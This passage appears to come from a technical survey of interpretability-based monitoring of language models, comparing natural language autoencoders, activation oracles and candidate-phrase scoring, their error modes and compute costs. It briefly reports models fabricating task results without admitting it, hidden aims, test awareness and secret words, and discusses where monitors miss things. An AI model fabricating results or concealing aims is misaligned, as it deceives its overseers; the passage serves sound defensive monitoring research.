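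Looking for claims that repeat across descriptions works well against random errors. If each of ten descriptions had an independent 10% chance of containing the same false claim, the claim would appear in five or more of them less than 0.2% of the time. This check doesn't work against systematic errors, such as the code phrase about double-checking, which would appear in all ten.

Šekrst and Geld reply to the second half of the advice. Researchers can use the training data to check a hypothesis about language switching, but no record exists of whether a model believed it was in a test or had a hidden aim. Independent checks are therefore missing where an NLA would be most valuable.

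This is a strong objection to trusting a single description, but researchers can still measure how often an NLA is right by creating situations in which they know the answer, as in the audit game. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 62 office tasks that it couldn't complete because information was missing. They kept the cases in which the model reliably invented a result without admitting it, then checked whether NLA descriptions referred to fabrication, with phrases such as "mock license records". On transcripts without fabrication, about 1% of descriptions raised a false alarm. An operator can use such a test to estimate error rates if real cases resemble the constructed ones. However, the results of this test varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use it to compare versions of the NLA.

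As with latents, even an accurate description doesn't show that the model uses the information, as Munigety points out.

### Activation oracles and candidate phrases

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name. Researchers train an oracle on activations for which they already know the answer, often because an instruction in the prompt determined it. For example, if the prompt told the model to talk about quantum mechanics, the correct answer to a question about the topic is "quantum mechanics".

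An operator can ask an oracle directly about a property instead of hoping that a description mentions it. But if the operator asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may give a plausible but false answer based on the question alone. An NLA receives no such question, so if it mentions Russian, that is better evidence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found both problems. Scores shifted by up to about ten percentage points when they reworded a question. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle's output gave a confident but made-up reason involving memorable brand names. The researchers had trained these oracles on a single, narrow set of questions, so better training might reduce such errors.

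Oracles trained from an NLA's verbalizer were better than those trained from the ordinary model. A simpler method, first training the model to reproduce the tokens before an activation, often worked as well and took less compute. With too much of this training, though, the oracle sometimes produced an attempted reconstruction of the text instead of answering the question.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a third approach, which scores candidate phrases instead of generating free-form text. The method derives a direction from each phrase and compares it with the activation. Because the phrases are fixed, the method can't add invented details, but it can report only those phrases.

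| Method | Where the words come from | A likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled SAE latent | A model that read examples of text on which the latent fires | The label is too broad, too narrow or ambiguous |
| Natural language autoencoder | A verbalizer that earns reward when its text allows a good reconstruction | Details are false, or the text identifies the activation without explaining it |
| Activation oracle | A model trained on questions with known answers | The answer follows from the question instead of the activation |
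| Candidate scoring | A set of phrases to compare with the activation | The right phrase is not among the candidates |

### Cost and use

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it reads, and the verbalizer is as large as the monitored model. Describing every token of a 2,000-token answer would produce a million tokens. By comparison, the SAE in the previous section added less than 2% to the computation for each token. Delay would also be a problem, because at 50 tokens per second one description takes ten seconds, during which the monitored model could write another 500 tokens.

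Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Anthropic also rules out large-scale monitoring during training for now. It uses NLAs in pre-release audits, including those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, where researchers choose which parts of a transcript to examine. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers also used NLAs while training Claude Opus 4.8. The oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained answered test questions and did not monitor live traffic. An oracle's answer can be much shorter than an NLA description, but each answer still requires running a large language model.

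Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or about 576 processor-hours. An operator may not need to repeat this after every small update. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs lost little explained variance on lightly fine-tuned versions of the original model. Explained variance measures only reconstruction, so the operator would still need to check the descriptions separately.

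Averaging activations can greatly reduce the compute needed to describe them. Bazzani and Mossing limited their NLA to 150 tokens per description and tested it on averages of up to 256 activations, so at the greatest width it writes at most 0.6 tokens for each token it covers. Whether information survives averaging depends on how long it remains in the activations. Fabrication became easier to detect as the window widened, until the window extended beyond the invented passage. In another test, models had a secret word that showed up mainly at the start of their answers, and wider averages made the word harder to recover.

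An NLA could also describe only sessions that a monitor that uses less compute has flagged. Suppose a probe flags 5.5% of sessions and the NLA describes 50 tokens in each, using 500 tokens per description. The NLA would then generate 25,000 tokens per flagged session. Averaged across all sessions, this is 1,375 tokens, or about two thirds of the length of a 2,000-token answer. The descriptions would give a reviewer some possible reasons for an alarm.
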